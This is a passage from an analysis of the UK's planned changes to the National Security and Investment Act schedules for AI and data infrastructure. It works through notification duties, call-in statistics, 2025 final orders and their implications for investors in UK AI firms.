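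An exemption for small, non-critical sites would be hard to apply because a colocation operator, which rents out space for servers, may not know whether a tenant's servers hold a hospital's records or host a shop's website. The revised Schedule 7 would not reliably catch the sensitive sites either, since an operator without access to its tenants' data may not handle any OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material.

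The second ground is weaker because it is an objection only to a threshold applied to each site separately. Twenty sites of 0.9 MW add up to 18 MW, and a threshold based on the buyer's combined capacity would cover them. The UK government plans this kind of test for energy, with notification at 500 MW of cumulative capacity and at each further 500 MW. It has not explained why a similar test with a lower threshold would not work for data centres. One possible reason is that a data centre's capacity is harder to verify than a power station's, but the cyber security Bill relies on the same kind of measurement.

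The two laws also have different purposes, so their thresholds need not match. The Bill imposes continuing duties on whoever runs a data centre, so it makes sense to spare small operators the expense. Mandatory notification applies only when control changes hands, and its purpose is to tell the government who the new owner will be. MPs voted 255 to 77 against an amendment to the Bill that would have required a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Screening acquisitions therefore remains the more direct way to deal with a hostile owner.

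Still, the refusal to set a threshold means that investors in the many smaller operators will have to wait for clearance. A threshold would have benefited those operators, and almost any sensible one would still have covered the ten that, according to the factsheet, account for 80% of the industry's revenue and about two-thirds of its live capacity.

The government promised one technical amendment, to make the definition of a data centre cover "each relevant activity" separately. This may be meant to stop operators from arguing that they fall outside the definition because they store data but do not process it. The government has not published the wording.

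### Three companies

Schedule 6 already covers a company that designs processor cores and licenses them to manufacturers, as Arm does, and the new schedule will too. Such a company has no factory, but it owns and supplies processor designs. A manufacturer that puts a licensed core into its own chip is exploiting intellectual property relating to processors, so anyone taking control of that manufacturer may also have to notify the government. A contractor that checks the core for errors may own nothing that Schedule 6 lists, and whether its work belongs to the "wider design process" depends on the final text.

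The second company runs a 0.3 MW colocation site for 40 local businesses and has no government customers. Today a buyer of its shares does not have to notify under Schedule 9 unless public networks exchange data at the site or connect there to a submarine cable. Under the March 2026 response, the buyer would have to notify, but a buyer of only the building and equipment would not, because these are assets.

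It is still unclear how small a facility can be and count as a data centre. The cyber security Bill requires a dedicated facility with supporting power, cooling and security systems, which excludes smaller server rooms, as Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* points out. The government has not said whether Schedule 9 will also exclude them. If it does not, an IT support firm that keeps a few clients' servers in a back room may count as operating a data centre.

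The third company owns 800 AI processors, keeps them in leased space in another company's data centre, and rents them out by the hour. Owning chips does not by itself bring the company under Schedule 6, because the activities listed there concern intellectual property, security services and manufacture. The current Schedule 9 applies only if the company handles data for a listed authority or provides network interconnection.

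Under the planned text, the landlord is the obvious data centre operator, but the tenant probably falls within the schedule as well, because renting out processors is infrastructure as a service. This is uncertain because the UK government says it will cover "certain" cloud providers, but its response does not give the conditions. A company that hands over whole machines for months at a time might argue that it hires out equipment and does not provide a cloud service. RPC's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consults on proposed data infrastructure* describes an earlier government consultation that distinguished colocation from "co-hosting", in which the provider supplies the servers as well as the space and the building's support systems. That distinction would not have resolved the point, because the tenant supplies servers in a building that somebody else runs.

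The duty to notify also depends on work being done in the UK, which could be hard to establish. If the processors were in Norway and the staff who managed them were in Leeds, the buyer would have to decide where the renting took place, and the Regulations contain no test for that.

A buyer facing significant uncertainty can ask the government for a view, according to the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on notifiable acquisitions*, but the answer is not legal advice. Reed Smith, the law firm that published *Key outcomes of the government's response*, told the consultation that most businesses would still need professional advice because the Regulations are technical. The firm has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right about the company renting out AI processors.

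## What the changes mean for investors in UK AI firms

For most investors in AI companies, the revision will mainly affect whether they have to file and wait, because the government restricts very few deals. It received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before. It reviewed 1,220 of them and cleared 95.6% without an in-depth review, according to the Cabinet Office. It called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified, and made nine final orders, only one of which blocked a deal. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) records that the parties withdrew from another four deals after a call-in.

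### Which deals the government examined

AI featured in 7% of call-ins (about four deals), down from 21% (about 12) a year earlier, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). Data infrastructure rose from 11% (about six deals) to 30% (18). It also featured in three of the nine final orders, whereas AI and computing hardware featured in none. The shares overlap because one deal can involve several areas.

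Baker McKenzie treats these shifts as an early sign of government priorities and suggests that official interest in data centres may explain the second shift. That is possible, but the current schedule leaves out most purely commercial data centres, so many of the 18 deals may have involved suppliers that handle public-sector data. AI call-ins fell while the AI schedule stayed the same, and with numbers this small they could rise again next year.

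No final orders were made under computing hardware, but the government may still have intervened in acquisitions of chip companies. Many of these companies also fall within advanced materials, which featured in five of the nine orders.

Acquirers with UK links featured in 52% of call-ins, those with Chinese links in 30% and those with US links in 23%. These figures total more than 100% because a deal can have several acquirers and an acquirer can have links to several countries. A link can be based on where the immediate buyer or its ultimate owners are headquartered, so a London fund with a Chinese parent could count as both British and Chinese.

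Chinese-linked buyers accounted for only 2% of accepted notifications, or roughly 25 filings, but about 18 call-ins. US-linked buyers accounted for about 350 filings and 14 call-ins. These figures don't give an exact call-in rate because some call-ins involved deals that nobody had notified, but the difference is far too large to be explained by those deals. Buyers often still get approval after a call-in. The government cleared 44 deals unconditionally after an in-depth review, including about 14 with a Chinese-linked acquirer.

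### Three interventions from 2025

Agile Analog designs analogue circuits for other companies' chips. Delin Ventures bought a further 48.9% of the company, which took its holding to at least 75%. Delin's founder, Igor Linshits, was a developer of the Russian internet company mail.ru, according to *Delin's control of UK's Agile cleared with security conditions* (Menon, 2025). The government allowed the purchase but was concerned about Agile Analog's role as a supplier to the microelectronics industry. Under the conditions in the UK government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025), the companies must meet requirements on the board's membership and decision-making, some directors need UK security vetting, and the government must receive notice before assets or intellectual property move to Delin.

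The second case shows how late the government can intervene. On 22 April 2022, Laviks Limited gained indirect control of all the shares in RETN, a network operator, and Astern GmbH gained material influence over RETN. The government made its final order more than three years later, on 24 July 2025. The UK government's *Acquisitions of interest in RETN Limited by Laviks Limited and Astern GmbH* (2025) requires RETN to give the Investment Security Unit certain information about possible contracts with public authorities. The government named RETN's role in UK telecommunications as the risk, so this may not be one of the three data infrastructure orders.

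The third case involved a much smaller stake. Paragraf makes electronic devices from graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. An investor from the United Arab Emirates arranged to buy 7.82% of the company and then another 4.98%, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of fully diluted 12.8% of shareholding in Paragraf Limited*. The percentages are "fully diluted", meaning they include shares the company may still have to issue, for example to staff with options. The combined stake was about half the size that triggers mandatory notification, but the government still made a final order.

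Mandatory notification would not have covered the one deal that the government blocked, because buyers of assets never have to notify. In that deal, Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology and a planned UK joint venture wanted to acquire assets from Versarien, a British graphene company.

By Baker McKenzie's count, five of the nine final orders involved deals that the parties notified only after completion or not at all. The firm concludes that early engagement may reduce the risk of intervention. The count is weak evidence for that, because officials presumably look for unnotified deals that already seem risky, but it shows that the government finds and restricts deals outside the normal filing process.

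Published cases give AI investors limited guidance. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains that the government must publish a notice when it makes a final order, but the law does not require it to publish anything about a deal before then. Investors therefore cannot look up why officials called in about four AI deals last year, or what reassured them about the ones they cleared.

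### A fund buys into a model developer

Suppose an overseas fund buys 20% of the shares in a UK company that trains a general-purpose language model and sells it for translation and drafting. The fund later increases its holding to 30%. The company does no work on robotics, cyber security, or identifying or tracking anything. The table also shows what would happen if the fund took a licence to the company's code instead of buying shares.

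| Step | Duty to notify under the Regulations in force | Duty to notify under the March 2026 response | Can the government call it in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 20%, with no board seat or special rights | No | No | Only if the fund has material influence in practice |
| Buys 20%, with a board seat and a say over strategy | No | No | Yes, if this amounts to material influence |
| Goes from 20% to 30% | No, because the company's work serves no listed purpose | Yes, because the company creates AI systems (wording awaited) | Yes |
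| Takes a licence to the code instead of shares | No | No | Yes, as an acquisition of an asset |

The revision changes only the third step. At present the fund can complete that purchase on the day it signs. Under the new schedule it would have to file first and could wait about eight weeks for acceptance and a decision. A start-up that is running out of money might need a loan to cover the wait. If the government called the deal in and imposed conditions, the wait would be much longer. The median time from filing to final order, including pauses, was 122 working days (more than five months), according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

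If a fund signs a deal before the new regulations take effect and completes it afterwards, the completion date is likely to matter more than the signing date, because the duty to notify applies to gaining control. The fund should expect to need approval unless the regulations exempt deals already under way.

If the fund gets a board seat with its 20% stake, it can either complete without notifying the government and accept that the deal might be called in later, or file voluntarily and get an answer. Buyers made 147 voluntary filings in the year to March 2026, and White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) gives certainty as one reason for filing. Clearance at 20% would not cover the later rise to 30%, which is a new gain of control. But the government dealt with both stages of the Paragraf investment in one order, so a fund with firm plans for a second purchase may be able to present the two together.

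Under the March 2026 response, the buyer of a retailer that identifies shoplifters with licensed camera software would no longer have to notify under the AI schedule. The government could still call the deal in if it suspected a risk, perhaps because of who would gain access to the footage. Not notifying saves the buyer about eight weeks, but the deal completes without the protection of a clearance. That is probably a good trade-off when the target is an ordinary retailer, though a buyer with links to a hostile state might still be wise to notify voluntarily.

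### How many more filings, and at what cost

The government estimated that the whole package could lead to anywhere from about 10 fewer notifications a year to about 35 more (Taylor Wessing, 2026). That is a fall of less than 1% or a rise of less than 3% from last year's total. Notifications grew by 181 last year with no change in the rules, about five times the government's upper estimate.

A few respondents thought the government had underestimated the increase in notifications from data centres. The government replied that the available data made accurate prediction difficult. It kept its original estimates and promised to monitor the number of notifications.

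The respondents have a point, because the new data infrastructure schedule has no size threshold. An investor that bought 20 small hosting companies in separate deals could have to file 20 times, more than half of the upper estimate for the entire package. But the number of notifications depends on the number of deals, and hundreds of newly covered companies might produce only a handful a year. The updated impact assessment should make this easier to judge if it gives separate figures for each schedule. It should also take account of the narrower AI schedule, which the government promised only after making its original estimates.

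The number of filings also doesn't capture the whole burden, because companies have to pay for advice even when they don't need to file. Working out whether fine-tuning "modifies" a system may cost much the same in a £500,000 funding round as in a £50 million one, so Reed Smith's warning that lawyers will still be needed is more serious for small AI companies than for large ones.

The AI changes will also do little to shorten the queue, because officials will still have several hundred defence filings to review alongside those from AI investors. Defence featured in 58% of notifications, military and dual-use items in 23%, and critical suppliers to government in 20%. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) says the reforms leave these three areas largely untouched and are unlikely to stop the number of filings from rising. Clifford Chance expects any reduction to be modest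 unless the government substantially narrows the mandatory list.

### Reorganisations and insolvencies

A separate change could remove some of the least useful filings. At present, a group may need approval to move a subsidiary from one of its companies to another, even though the ultimate owner stays the same. The same rule can affect AI start-ups that put a new holding company above the existing one before a funding round. The new parent gains control of the start-up, so it has to notify if the start-up does listed work.

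In July 2025 the government announced plans to exempt certain internal reorganisations and some insolvency appointments. Irwin Mitchell pointed out that the March 2026 response did not address these plans. The Cabinet Office's promise of legislation in July 2026 mentioned internal reorganisations but not insolvency appointments, though White & Case expects the legislation to exempt the appointment of liquidators too.

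Mitchell and colleagues think it is unclear how much of the original plan will survive, and whether the exemption will cover all internal reorganisations or only some. The exemption's scope matters to a start-up that adds a holding company and an outside investor at the same time, because its ultimate ownership would then change. The insolvency exemption, as announced, would let a liquidator take office without approval, but anyone who then bought a controlling stake in an AI subsidiary from the liquidator would be treated like any other acquirer.

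Groups must keep filing until legislation takes effect. The government has not published a draft of either exemption, so an AI company planning a reorganisation for early 2027 should allow time for clearance.

### Better targeting, modest reform or ministerial judgement

The government says the reform will make the list clearer and better targeted. Dropping companies that only use off-the-shelf AI tools is an improvement, since buying a company that uses a licensed chatbot usually poses little risk. Whether the schedule covers the right developers depends on whether it is limited to "advanced" AI. The Cabinet Office used that word for the developers' AI in July 2026, but not when it described Condition A four months earlier. If the final schedule covers everyone who creates or modifies an AI system, it will include many developers whose work has no bearing on national security.

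Mitchell and colleagues are less impressed, describing many of the changes as definitional tweaks or slight adjustments of scope. They see more to gain from removing internal reorganisations from the notification requirement, which would let officials concentrate on deals that might carry a risk. By their comparison, the UK already receives almost four times as many notifications as Germany. Their criticism is hard to dispute on workload, but it has less force for an individual AI company, because a small change in wording can determine whether its investors must wait two months.

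RUSI's commentary puts less weight on the list. Spacie argues that the outcome of a difficult case depends on which capabilities ministers think Britain must control, and their view can change even if the Regulations don't. He describes a government under conflicting pressures. Political concern about dependence on American technology has grown since President Trump's re-election, while the Treasury and other economic departments have tried to encourage investment, particularly from China. When QD Oxford UK bought Oxford Nanoscience in 2025, the government required manufacture and supply to continue from the UK.

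The government called in 4.4% of the notified deals it reviewed in 2023–24, 4.5% the next year and 4.4% the year after, which is some evidence against expecting sudden swings. But there can be large changes within one sector even when the overall rate is steady, as the AI and data infrastructure figures show.

The Investment Security Unit, which screens acquisitions, has also moved from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Ministers announced the transfer on 21 July 2026, the day after Andy Burnham's government took office. Goodwin thinks the new government's emphasis on growth and national resilience could lead to more enforcement, although a business department might be expected to favour investment.

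If the government intervenes in an AI investment, it will most likely impose conditions. Katten (2026) advises buyers in sectors where this has happened before, including data infrastructure, to estimate the commercial effect of conditions and consider protecting themselves through the price or an indemnity. The same approach makes sense for investors in a model developer. Having to accept vetted directors and give notice before moving intellectual property may matter little to a fund seeking a financial return. But such conditions could remove much of the reason for the deal if the buyer is a technology company that plans to merge the developer's models into its own products.
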